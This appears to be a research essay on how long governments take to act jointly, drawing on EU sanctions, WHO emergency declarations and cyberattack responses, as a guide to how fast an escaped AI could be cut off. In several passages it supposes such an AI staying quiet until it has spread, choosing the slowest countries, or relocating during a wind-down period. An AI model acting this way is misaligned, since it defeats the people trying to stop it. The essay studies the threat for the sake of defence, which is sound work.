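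Officials had a similar head start on the MH17 sanctions. In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, EU leaders asked for possible economic measures against Russia to be prepared. When a missile brought down the airliner over eastern Ukraine in July, killing all 298 people on board, most of them Dutch, officials already had options to work from.

Kuwait is therefore the more impressive case. Few governments had expected Iraq to occupy Kuwait, yet the Security Council imposed an embargo four days after the invasion. The embargo covered nearly all trade, which helped. A total ban is probably easier to write than a partial one, because nobody has to decide which chemicals, banks or ships to leave out. An order to withdraw everything that a particular AI runs on would have the same advantage, but somebody would first have to find out what it was running on.

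These crises also gave every government the same news on the same day. The average wait of 7.8 days for 27 governments assumed that they decide independently, but in February 2022 they clearly moved together. Some evidence suggests that governments do this more generally. In *Speed of Aid*, Fuchs and Siewers analysed the daily aid decisions of 43 donor countries after 516 sudden natural disasters between 2000 and 2022. They found that donors follow their peers' commitments, that they react faster to those of their trade competitors, and that certain donors naturally tend to move first for each recipient. Donors don't need one another's permission to send aid, so the study is of little use for understanding vetoes, but it suggests that an early decision by a few governments can speed up the others.

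Attribution took hardly any time in 1990 or 2022, since Iraq and Russia had sent their armies across a border. It was much harder after MH17 was shot down, and international investigators did not name the Russian brigade that had supplied the missile until May 2018, almost four years later. The EU could act after two weeks because it based its sanctions on Russia's broader role in destabilizing Ukraine, which it did not need the investigators to prove. Parties trying to stop an AI could rarely act without the details in this way, because they might be sure that a model had escaped and still not know which accounts to close.

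### What the slow ones were waiting for

In 2020 the EU's foreign ministers agreed to support sanctions on Belarus five days after its disputed election, but took another 49 days to adopt them. Cyprus delayed the sanctions because it also wanted the EU to sanction Turkey, which was drilling for gas in waters that Cyprus claimed. Cyprus did not object to punishing officials in Belarus. The heads of government settled the matter at a summit on 1 and 2 October.

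Szép treats the episode as proof that one member can block the EU even in urgent cases, and contrasts it with the relatively quick reaction of the United Kingdom, which had left the EU and could decide for itself. But Britain announced its sanctions on 29 September, 51 days after the election and only three days before the EU. Unanimity may therefore explain less of the delay than the Cypriot veto suggests, although Britain may have been waiting for its allies.

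The 20th package against Russia met more resistance. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urged governments to back it quickly when she presented it on 6 February 2026, according to BTA's *European Commission President von der Leyen Sets Out New EU Sanctions Proposal*. It was blocked at a meeting of foreign ministers on 23 February, and vetoes from Hungary and Slovakia kept it blocked for two months. The day after the meeting, von der Leyen was confident that it would pass, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Adoption of 20th sanctions package against Russia is only matter of time* (2026). It passed 58 days later. Such a delay is tolerable for sanctions, which still hurt Russia when they come late, but if governments were 58 days late in cutting off an AI, it might already have moved beyond their reach.

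Several governments wanted concessions in return for their votes on the 21st package. Liboreiro and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia*, report that Greece, home to the world's largest merchant fleet, refused to approve the package until the others let EU ships keep carrying Russian LNG to customers outside the EU, which meant reopening a ban that all 27 had already agreed on. Bulgaria got the head of the Russian Orthodox Church and the founder of the oil company Lukoil taken off the list. Portugal and Germany objected to restrictions on Russian cod and pollock. Austria obtained a promise to reconsider taking a company off the blacklist, which would help an Austrian bank recover a €2.1 billion loss.

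The Greek veto closely resembles the war of attrition that Alesina and Drazen described, with Greece outlasting the other governments. The 44 days between the proposal and its adoption are therefore a poor measure of how fast 27 willing governments can act. *The EU's twenty-first sanctions package against Russia* (Rudnik and Wiśniewska, 2026) reports nearly two months of negotiations, which may include consultations before the formal proposal, but this longer figure is a poor measure for the same reason.

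Packages also make vetoes more likely, because a dispute over one measure, such as a restriction on fish, can hold up an unrelated one, such as a ban on banks. Suppose a package contains 20 measures, each with an independent 5% chance of provoking a veto. The package then has a 64% chance of provoking at least one. Liboreiro and Bertuzzi report that some diplomats would rather adopt measures one by one as they become ready, as the EU already does with oil tankers. The same reasoning favours a narrow order against one AI over a broad order that also settles who compensates whom.

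The 19th sanctions package took 34 days, the 20th 76 and the 21st 44. The time has therefore not risen with every package, although one diplomat said that each is more complex than the last and takes longer to negotiate. Different governments now object. Hungary's former prime minister, Viktor Orbán, used to block packages so regularly that other countries could keep quiet about their own objections. Since he lost office, they have had to defend their interests openly.

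### Delay that governments chose

The EU's ban on seaborne imports of Russian crude took effect 284 days after the invasion of Ukraine. The Commission proposed the embargo after 69 days, and negotiating the proposal took only 30 more. The remaining 185 days, about two-thirds of the total, were a wind-down period that the governments gave themselves because they needed other suppliers. Even with that period, Hungary insisted on an exemption for oil that arrived by pipeline. The United States, which bought little Russian oil, announced a ban on 8 March, only 12 days after the invasion.

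The removal of banks from SWIFT followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. It took sixteen days, ten of them between adoption and effect. The 21st package's ban on doing business with a refinery in Georgia starts six months after adoption, according to the EEAS's *21st package of sanctions*. The package also created a legal basis for barring Russian soldiers from the EU, but the Council will decide later when the ban starts. The Commission's November proposal also included an entry ban for former soldiers.

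Customs officers could have turned oil tankers away in June, but governments chose to wait until December because an earlier date would have hurt them more. They might well allow a similar delay if an AI were running services that hospitals or banks used. The AI could use that wind-down period as a sanctioned company does, to move its business elsewhere.

Sanctions also tend to start slowly because they are often meant to persuade, so the pauses between steps are deliberate. Portela describes the EU's usual sequence. Sometimes the EU first passes a legal framework with an empty blacklist, as it did for Lebanon in July 2021, to give the target a last chance to change course. It then freezes the assets of some individuals and bans them from travelling, later stops the sale of arms and surveillance equipment, and only after that restricts trade and finance. In 2022 it skipped most of these steps.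 This reason for delay would not apply to a cut-off, because parties that want to stop an AI from running have no reason to begin with a warning, unless they hope to bargain with it.

Governments acted quickly after Iraq invaded Kuwait, but authorizing enforcement at sea took longer than banning the trade. The embargo was binding from 6 August 1990, four days after the invasion, and the European Community, the EU's predecessor, turned it into its own law two days later. Ships could still try to slip through, and the Security Council did not authorize navies to stop them until 25 August, nineteen days after the embargo began.

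### Larger samples, and the crises missing from them

A handful of famous cases can mislead, and researchers have tried to measure the speed of international organizations more systematically. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* proposes timing three stages: recognizing a crisis, deciding on measures and carrying them out. These roughly match detection, agreement and execution in a cut-off. The paper also considers how precise and binding the measures are, since a vague appeal is easier to issue quickly than an enforceable order. Its worked example is the 2014 Ebola outbreak, so it gives no figures for sanctions, though others could apply its method to them.

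Heidi Hardt's *Time to React* (2014) examines why some organizations respond to conflicts faster than others, drawing on interviews with decision-makers at the African Union, the EU, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. According to the Global Observatory's coverage of the book, response times vary markedly and can exceed a year. Hardt attributes much of the variation to institutional culture, meaning the informal norms and personal relations among the people who decide. If she is right, ambassadors who know and trust one another can settle matters in a phone call that strangers would refer to their capitals. She studies intervention in conflicts, including peacekeeping, which may require troops and money, so the longest delays overstate how long governments need for an order that requires only signatures.

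Giumelli and colleagues built a database of EU sanctions from November 1993 to December 2019, with 48 cases divided into 85 episodes. An episode lasted 55 months on average, but the study does not measure how long the EU took to adopt the sanctions. Asset freezes appear in 64 episodes, trade restrictions in only 15 and financial restrictions in 14. The EU has therefore had far more practice with measures that cost its members little, such as asset freezes, than with measures that lose its companies customers, as a cut-off usually would.

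With one exception, an arms embargo on China, the database includes only sanctions that the Council formally adopted. It leaves out crises in which the EU considered sanctions and did nothing, as does the table above. If governments adopted sanctions after 5, 10, 30 and 55 days in four of ten crises and never adopted them in the other six, a list of adopted sanctions would show an average delay of 25 days. But in an eleventh such crisis, governments would probably never adopt sanctions at all. Giumelli and colleagues mention an older dataset that also includes sanctions that governments only threatened, but it stops in 2005 and does not treat the EU as a separate case.

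In *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (2020), Martin Binder and Jonathan Golub studied how long civil conflicts took to reach the Council's agenda. They used survival analysis, a technique doctors use to study how long patients live, so that conflicts the Council ignored were counted too. Some conflicts reached the agenda within days, others took years or decades, and some never reached it. The speed depended partly on the interests of the five permanent members. It also depended on the interests of the elected members, the extent of disagreement within each group, and the severity of the conflict, including civilian deaths and effects on neighbouring countries. Even after a conflict reaches the agenda, the Council may discuss it for years without deciding anything.

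Counting the missing crises lowers the estimated odds that governments will act together at all. Those crises matter less to whether delay alone could lose the chance to stop an AI, because in many of them some government was probably unwilling to act. The fast cases matter more to that question. In those cases, 27 governments with drafts in hand agreed in one or two days, and a Security Council without a draft agreed in four.

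Both figures come from crises in which the governments that had to agree were already aligned. EU sanctions bind only people and companies under EU jurisdiction, and in 1990 neither the Soviet Union nor China chose to protect Iraq. If copies of an AI were running in the United States, China and Europe, the response would involve rival governments that seldom impose sanctions together, and each might first want to know whether the others had built the AI.

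## How long joint pandemic measures have taken

Pandemic measures are the closest historical match for a cut-off because an epidemic, unlike a country under sanctions, grows while governments confer, as the number of copies of an escaped AI might. Rival governments were also under common rules during COVID-19, when the International Health Regulations (IHR) bound 196 countries, including China, Russia and the United States.

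The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has sometimes declared an international emergency within two weeks of first hearing of an outbreak, and sometimes taken most of a year. A declaration doesn't itself close schools or borders, and after the one for COVID-19, most rich countries waited about six weeks before restricting daily life.

### From a sick patient to a national measure

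An outbreak is often discovered when a doctor or nurse notices something odd, such as several deaths on one ward, and tells the local health office. The International Health Regulations give the national government 48 hours to assess an urgent report and, if the outbreak could concern other countries, another 24 hours to notify WHO. WHO may also ask the government about news reports or rumours, and the government has 24 hours to give a first answer.

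WHO's Director-General next consults the affected country and, usually, an emergency committee of outside experts. The Director-General alone decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", and member governments have no vote or veto. The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, on matters such as screening travellers, but governments are free to ignore them. Each government chooses its own measures under its own laws.

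Unlike EU sanctions, a declaration requires very little of governments. The coordination delay in a pandemic therefore lasts until national measures take effect, which may be long after the declaration.

### The dates

| Emergency | First known cases | WHO learns of the outbreak | Declaration | Days from notice to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | By March 2009 | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 |
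| Ebola, West Africa | December 2013 | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | By July 2018 | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 8 December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox, worldwide spread | By early May 2022 | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Mpox, new variant in Central Africa | September 2023 | No single notice | 14 August 2024 | About 11 months after detection |
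| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Congo and Uganda | 24 April 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 16 May 2026 | 11 |

"Congo" here means the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The H1N1 count starts with Mexico's notice of an unexplained outbreak. If it started on 18 April 2009, when the United States reported a new flu virus, the time to the declaration would be only seven days.

Most of the long delays came from decisions to wait. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the West African Ebola outbreak met the legal conditions for an emergency in March 2014, five months before WHO declared one. During the next large Ebola outbreak, in eastern Congo, the emergency committee advised against a declaration three times before recommending one. In June 2022 the emergency committee for mpox also advised against a declaration, though the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could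 legally have made one anyway. He did so a month later, while the committee's members still disagreed.

In the H1N1, West African Ebola and Zika emergencies, slow mobilization caused more delay than poor surveillance. The world responded faster when the disease was new, when no holidays interfered and when Americans had caught it, but not when the disease was deadlier or threatened more people. Three cases are too few to establish any of this. In *How Is the World Responding to the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)*, Maffioli (2020) gives the opinion that governments reacted faster to COVID-19 than to Ebola in 2014 because China matters so much to the world economy. An AI that escaped from a large American company would probably get attention quickly.

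### Ten days to identify a virus, one to declare an emergency

On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in north-eastern Congo, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). A team investigated on 13 May, and on 15 May a laboratory identified Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus that causes most Ebola outbreaks. WHO declared an emergency the next day, so identifying the virus took ten of the eleven days between the alert and the declaration.

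A misleading test result probably delayed identification of the virus. The provincial laboratory checked 20 samples with a standard Ebola test, which is designed for the more common virus, and found nothing. Staff then had to send samples to the capital, Kinshasa, from a province where fighting makes transport dangerous. Similarly, a cloud company that searched its machines for known AI models could miss an unfamiliar one.

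The decision was quick because Tedros changed the order of the steps. Health Policy Watch reports that he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee. The legal basis he cites in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) has been in the Regulations since 2005. It allows a Director-General who agrees with the affected country to declare an emergency first and ask the committee only what to recommend. WHO could have done the same in 2014 if the West African governments had agreed. According to WHO, the committee met on 19 May 2026 and its recommendations followed on 22 May.

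The quick declaration did not stop the epidemic. WHO counted 534 confirmed cases in the two countries by 6 June, although part of the increase came from wider testing. WHO reported 6,757 in Congo alone by 7 September, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) puts the total at 11,613 by 17 November, with 5,678 deaths. It names worsening insecurity as the greatest obstacle to the response. Uganda, which the same declaration covered, did far better. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee praised Uganda's rapid control of the disease and noted that the country had found no new cases since 16 July. Uganda had only imported cases at first and no war in the affected area, so it could carry out measures that Congo could not.

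### The weeks after 30 January 2020

WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency 30 days after the first public report of the disease. Its emergency committee was split when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and it met again a week later. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19 at the request of WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. The panel more harshly criticised the response that followed, calling February 2020 a "lost month" in which most countries chose to wait and see although WHO had issued the highest alert its rules allowed.

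Some governments did act at once. On 31 January the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, and the ban took effect on 2 February. China had closed off Wuhan on 23 January, eight hours after announcing that it would, so even a drastic measure can take effect quickly. But closing schools and workplaces burdens a government's own voters far more than turning foreigners away does, and most governments put off such closures until March. Italy, the first European country with a large outbreak, discovered local spread on 21 February and imposed a national lockdown 17 days later.

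In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) tracked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. Almost 80% of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, though the disease had spread much further in some than in others.

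Sebhatu and colleagues estimated what made a government more or less likely to adopt a measure on any given day. Each earlier adoption by a country in the same region raised the rate of adoption by about 32%. A country's own death rate predicted adoption poorly. Stronger democracies were slower to adopt measures, though this result was barely statistically significant. They also responded more to what their neighbours did.

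Neighbouring governments also watched the same news from Italian hospitals, so some of this apparent imitation may have been a shared reaction to that news. Either way, they clearly did not decide independently, and they needed no treaty or joint vote to act within the same fortnight. The six weeks from the declaration to mid-March include much doubt and reluctance. The two weeks in March are closer to the time governments need once they are willing, although some were still hesitating even then. In the invented case of the escaped AI, two weeks would have been too long, because the parties had only seven days left when the engineer noticed the odd account.

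### What a week or two can cost

Suppose a country had 100 infected people on 30 January 2020, the number doubled every five days, and the government acted on 15 March. The number would have doubled nine times in those 45 days, reaching 51,200. If the government had acted a week earlier, the number would have been about 19,400, or 62% lower. If it had acted two weeks earlier, the number would have been about 7,400, or 86% lower.

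Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University found similar proportions using American data. They modelled how the virus spread within and between counties, fitted the model to reported cases and deaths, then reran it with the same control measures starting earlier. In May 2020 they estimated that acting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of the roughly 65,000 deaths reported by 3 May (55%), and acting two weeks earlier about 54,000 (83%). These estimates assume that Americans would have complied just as well before seeing full hospitals, which is doubtful.

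How much a delay matters depends on the disease. Confirmed Ebola cases in 2026 doubled roughly every 25 days between early June and early September. At that rate, cases would have grown by about a third in the eleven days from the alert to the declaration. Over the same period, COVID-19 infections in the example would have grown between four- and fivefold, and the number of copies of an AI that doubled daily would have grown about 2,000-fold. WHO's best performance would therefore be fast enough for some AI escapes and far too slow for others.

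### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

More time can pass before the first alert than WHO later takes to make its decision. Ebola spread in West Africa for about three months before anyone identified it. In 2021 researchers at Resolve to Save Lives, a health organization, and their colleagues proposed the "7-1-7" targets, which give a country at most 15 days: seven to detect an outbreak, one to notify the public health authorities, and seven to complete the first response, such as investigating the cases and confirming the disease in a laboratory.

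In a 2023 review of 41 outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, Aaron Bochner and colleagues found that only 11 met all three targets. Just over half met the detection target, about 70% met the notification target and about half met the response target. The targets cover only one country's first steps and don't include time for several governments to reach an agreement.

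Detection has been getting faster, at least in some places. Prevent Epidemics, a website on outbreak preparedness, reports that the usual time from first symptoms to detection in WHO's African Region fell from 14 days in 2017 to 7 in 2018 and 4 in 2019. In October, WHO (2026) set out a strategy for every country to be able to detect new health threats within 24 hours by 2030.

Researchers can time an outbreak only if someone noticed it and could work out when it began. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, which covers 347 outbreaks, left out 7 of the 73 otherwise suitable ones from its last five years because nobody knew when they had started. Even when a start date is recorded, the outbreak may have begun earlier. In 2026, WHO received its alert 11 days after the first known patient fell ill on 24 April, compared with the eight days that the 7-1-7 targets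 allow for detection and notification together. But by 15 May Congo had 246 suspected cases. To reach that number from one patient on 24 April, cases would have had to double every two or three days, far faster than they did later, and the virus can take up to three weeks to cause symptoms. Some of the 246 probably had other illnesses, but the outbreak had almost certainly begun before 24 April.

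People who investigate an escaped AI will face the same difficulty. The earliest unauthorized act they find in the records may not be the first, in which case the detection lag will look shorter than it was.

### Whether the new rules save time

WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. Each government must now name an authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations, which may speed up communication. The limits of 48 hours for assessment and 24 hours for notification stay the same. The amendments also add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which Tedros considered and rejected for the 2026 Ebola outbreak. This level might prompt action from governments that ignored the ordinary alarm in February 2020, but it might also give them a reason to wait until it is declared.

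The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty, has not yet made joint action faster. In December 2021, WHO's members decided to draft it. They adopted the main text in May 2025, but countries can't ratify it until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous germs and the benefits that come from them. They were still negotiating that annex in July 2026, according to WHO (2026). The Agreement could eventually speed up the development and distribution of vaccines and tests, but it gives WHO no power to order a lockdown or a travel ban, so each government would still decide on those itself.

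### Where the comparison breaks down

The years it took to bring COVID-19 under control don't show how long it would take to cut off an AI, because a cut-off needs no vaccine and the switches for servers and network connections already exist. In past outbreaks, according to *Developing Vaccines for SARS-CoV-2 and Future Epidemics and Pandemics*, vaccines came too late to make much difference to the course of the epidemic. Even for H1N1 in 2009, when companies already had factories for seasonal flu vaccines, production took five months. Only measures such as closures, travel bans and the isolation of patients are worth comparing with a cut-off.

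Lockdowns and contact tracing need more people than a narrow cut-off of an AI would. A lockdown works only if millions of people change their daily routines, and contact tracing means finding everyone the sick have met. By 15 May 2026, Congolese health workers had listed 65 contacts of Ebola patients, and several of them fell ill and died before anyone could isolate them. Closing a few hundred accounts at four cloud companies might take a few dozen employees. If they knew which accounts to close, they could finish much faster than governments acted in March 2020.

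On the other hand, an AI could plan in ways a virus can't. It could stay quiet until it had spread widely enough, choose the countries with the slowest governments, or prepare for a measure that ministers had announced but not yet carried out. Doctors discover a virus because it makes people ill, while a copy of an AI might run for months without troubling anyone. People who hear about an epidemic also start avoiding one another before any government tells them to, which slows the epidemic down, but nothing comparable would slow a program running on rented machines.

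Borders also help more against a virus than against an AI. Uganda could protect its people while the epidemic next door kept growing, because infected travellers arrive one at a time and officials can screen them. A government that removed every copy of an AI from its territory would gain less, since copies abroad could still reach its networks within seconds.

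## How long joint responses to cyberattacks have taken

Self-copying software can spread worldwide within minutes, so some cyberattacks are closer than epidemics to the speed at which an AI could spread. Governments and companies have usually warned one another within a day of noticing an attack. Repairing the flaw that the attacker used has taken weeks or years, publicly naming a state as the attacker has taken two to eight months, and the EU's first joint penalties took more than three years.

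In the table, day 0 is the day the attack started, except for SolarWinds, Exchange and Log4Shell, where it is the day the public learned of them. Numbers are days after day 0 unless marked otherwise.

| Attack | Day 0 | Public warning | Fix available | Governments jointly name a state | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, a worm in database servers | 25 Jan 2003 | 0 | Six months before | Never | None |
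| WannaCry, a worm that locked files for ransom | 12 May 2017 | 0 | 59 days before | North Korea (220) | EU sanctions (1,175) |
| NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data | 27 June 2017 | 0 | 105 days before, for one of the flaws it used | Russia (233) | EU sanctions (1,129) |
| SolarWinds, spying through a software update | 13 Dec 2020 | 0 | 2 | Russia (123) | US sanctions (123) |
| Exchange, break-ins to Microsoft email servers | 2 March 2021 | 0 | 0 | China (139) | None with the naming |
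| Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software component | 9 Dec 2021 | 1 | 1 | Many separate attackers | None |
| Viasat, an attack on satellite modems | 24 Feb 2022 | 21 | Replacement modems over several weeks | Russia (75) | None with the naming |

### Ten minutes in January 2003

Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, timed it by monitoring blocks of internet addresses, including an unused network, for its probes. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

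If the Slammer worm had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, one copy would have become 75,000 in about 2.3 minutes. It took longer because its copies soon competed for the same network capacity and wasted probes on machines that were already infected or immune.

Many sites began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) calls this a quick response. It relieved the congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. Blocking also caused unusually little disruption, since little important traffic needed the channel the worm used. The paper adds that if the worm had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. It concludes that only automatic defences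 could work against a worm this fast.

An AI could hardly spread as fast as the Slammer worm, which was 376 bytes long, fitted into a single packet of data and ran on ordinary servers. The weights of a leading AI model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, about a billion times as much, and need specialised processors. A much smaller difference made the Code Red worm of 2001 slower than Slammer. It searched for victims in the same random way but had to wait for each machine to reply, and its numbers took 37 minutes to double.

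### Warnings within hours

WannaCry began on a Friday morning and hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Jeanette Manfra of the Department of Homeland Security described the American response at a White House briefing that December. Her department first heard of the worm from partners in Asia and the Pacific. By mid-afternoon she had all the major internet providers on the telephone or in her operations room, and by nine in the evening more than 30 companies had joined the calls. The department published technical advice that night. The companies took part voluntarily, and nobody had to vote on the response.

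National Health Service (NHS) England declared the cyberattack a major incident at 4 pm and took over coordination at 6:45 pm, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). The Department of Health had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it with local hospitals, so it was unclear who should lead, and some organizations reported the attack to the local police.

Many of the trusts that run the hospitals acted before anyone told them to. The worm locked devices at 34 of the 236 trusts. Another 46 were not counted as infected but reported disruption, in many cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Those shutdowns probably protected some machines, but they also cut the trusts off from the national bodies trying to advise them, and staff resorted to WhatsApp on their own phones. People who disconnect networks to contain an AI could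 likewise lose the channels they need to agree on the next step.

That evening, a security researcher stopped the worm from locking more devices by activating a "kill-switch" in its code. He did not need anyone's agreement to do this. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, admitted at the White House briefing that the country had been partly lucky and could not count on such luck again.

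Warnings come this quickly only after somebody notices the attack. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* dates the infection of thousands of routers to October 2017 and the joint British and American alert about it to April 2018. SolarWinds customers began installing the spies' hidden code with an ordinary software update in March 2020, about 260 days before the public warning.

The SolarWinds response also included something close to a cut-off. On the day of the warning, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected software at once and to report back by noon the next day. CISA had the authority to give these agencies orders, so it did not need to negotiate. But the spies had already used the software to get into other systems at some of their targets, and switching it off did not remove them from those systems.

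### Repairs that took weeks or years

Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited 59 days before the attack. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent hospitals critical alerts in March and April but could not force them to act. It had inspected cybersecurity at 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, according to the National Audit Office.

NotPetya exploited the same flaw as WannaCry, 46 days after that attack had made the danger widely known. It disabled about 49,000 systems in 65 countries and caused around $10 billion in damage. Unpatched machines only partly explain the damage, because NotPetya could also spread using stolen passwords.

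Warnings about Log4Shell went out quickly, but repairs have been very slow. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs use to record their activity. Log4j's volunteer maintainers published a fix within a day of the disclosure, then three more releases that month as people found further problems. On 17 December 2021, CISA ordered US federal agencies to act within six days, and on 22 December the cybersecurity agencies of five countries issued joint advice. Yet in July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

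The main difficulty was that many organizations didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j. Cloud companies would face a similar problem in searching for hidden copies of an AI, except that the AI might move while they looked.

Owners repaired the Exchange servers much faster. Microsoft counted nearly 400,000 vulnerable servers at the beginning of March 2021 and reported three weeks later that 92% were patched or otherwise protected. A patch keeps new intruders out but doesn't remove those already inside. On 13 April, 42 days after the fix came out, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed back doors from hundreds of American computers, with a court's permission but without first asking the owners. Authorities might use the same method to delete an AI's copies from other people's machines, though an American court can't authorize it for a server in Japan.

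### Why naming a state takes months

Investigators had a good idea of who was behind the WannaCry attack long before governments jointly said so. *Attribution* (Bendiek and Schulze, 2021) recounts that the security company Symantec linked the worm to a North Korean hacking group ten days after the attack. By mid-June, 33 days after the attack, the American and British signals intelligence agencies had blamed North Korea with moderate confidence. Governments made the joint public accusation on 18 December, seven months after the attack and roughly six months after the agencies had reached a view that might well have justified a minor, reversible measure.

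When a reporter at the White House asked whether the government had been too slow, Bossert said that being right mattered more than being fast, because a false accusation would have hurt the country's reputation and security more than a quick one would have helped. Investigators have to work out who carried out an attack and for whom. Similar code is weak evidence, because hackers borrow one another's tools and the person who wrote a program may not be the one who used it. The best evidence is often secret, and publishing it can expose the source.

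Governments can coordinate the announcement itself in a day or so. Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, and the United States followed within hours, according to RFE/RL. The Australian Government (2018) joined them the next day, after consulting both. A newspaper had reported in January that the CIA had reached the same conclusion with high confidence.

Diplomacy and governments' own choices seem to account for most of the remaining time. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-backed group for the Exchange break-ins on the day it released the fix, but the United States, the EU, NATO and others took another 139 days to issue coordinated statements. The Viasat attack disrupted Ukrainian communications, beginning about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. There were few plausible suspects, but governments still took 75 days to name Russia.

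Joint responses are particularly difficult for the EU because each member state decides for itself whom to blame for a cyberattack. Bendiek and Schulze found that only a few, including France, Germany, Estonia and the Netherlands, can investigate such attacks and are willing to share what they learn. The others have to rely on those findings or on intelligence from the United States and Britain.

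The penalties took longer still. The EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* lists six people and three organizations that the EU punished with asset freezes and travel bans on 30 July 2020 for WannaCry, NotPetya and two other operations. The sanctions came 1,175 days after WannaCry. The EU had adopted rules for sanctions of this kind in May 2019, 735 days after the attack, and took another 440 days to use them. Anyone on the list can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, so the governments also needed evidence they could defend there.

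These intervals are poor estimates of how fast willing governments could act. Both worms had long since stopped spreading, so another month's delay did little harm. The sanctions were also mild. Some of the Russian officers on the list were already under the same restrictions for other reasons, and only six of the 27 member states publicly backed the 2020 measures against Russia. On the other hand, the intervals include only cases in which governments succeeded in naming a state, and leave out attacks such as Slammer, whose author has never been identified.

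### What a cut-off would have to prove

People contained these attacks without waiting for governments to name those responsible. The researcher stopped WannaCry about seven months before the joint accusation, and CISA ordered SolarWinds software disconnected four months before the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Network operators blocked Slammer without learning who wrote it. To close an account or block a connection, a company has to know what a program is doing and where it is running, but not who is ultimately responsible.

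A cut-off can also rest on weaker evidence than an accusation because mistakes are easier to correct. A cloud company that wrongly closes an account can reopen it the next day and compensate the customer, but a government's false accusation against a nuclear power is much harder to take back. In the earlier calculation, a narrow cut-off was usually worth ordering at a 30% chance that an AI had escaped, a probability at which no government would accuse another.

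The parties have to establish whose model is running, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Even when everyone agrees that an intruder must be removed, responders also often take time to watch it first, because removing it from one machine warns it to hide on the others.

The question of who is responsible comes back in full when copies of the AI are running in a rival country. Suppose Washington asks Beijing to shut down servers at a Chinese company because an American model has escaped onto them. Chinese officials may wonder whether the program is an American spying operation, or whether the request is a trick to disable a competitor. They would want evidence, and some of the best evidence might be secret. If a government were deliberately running the AI, others would have to decide whether to confront it, and the months that governments took to publicly blame Russia or China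 for cyberattacks would be a more relevant guide to how long a response might take.

One of the EU's options during a cyberattack is to disable the server it is coming from, but Bendiek and Schulze expect that getting all 27 governments to agree to this would probably be too complex and too slow in an emergency. They recommend letting a qualified majority adopt cyber sanctions. This would stop a single country from vetoing sanctions, but investigators would not get their evidence any sooner.

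### The EU's present deadlines

The EU's main cybersecurity law, NIS2, now sets deadlines for reporting significant incidents. Member states had to apply it from October 2024, though many were late in passing the national laws. It covers companies in important sectors, including cloud and data-centre providers. They must send their national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The authority should reply within 24 hours of the early warning if it can. None of these deadlines starts until the company becomes aware of the incident, so they don't limit how long an intruder can go unnoticed.

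National officials then share information through two networks. One connects technical response teams, and the other, EU-CyCLONe, connects the authorities that manage cyber crises and briefs the politicians above them. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), known as the Cyber Blueprint, describes how everyone involved should work together. Each network decides for itself when to activate. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency decides whether to start political coordination, and each member state keeps the main responsibility for its own response.

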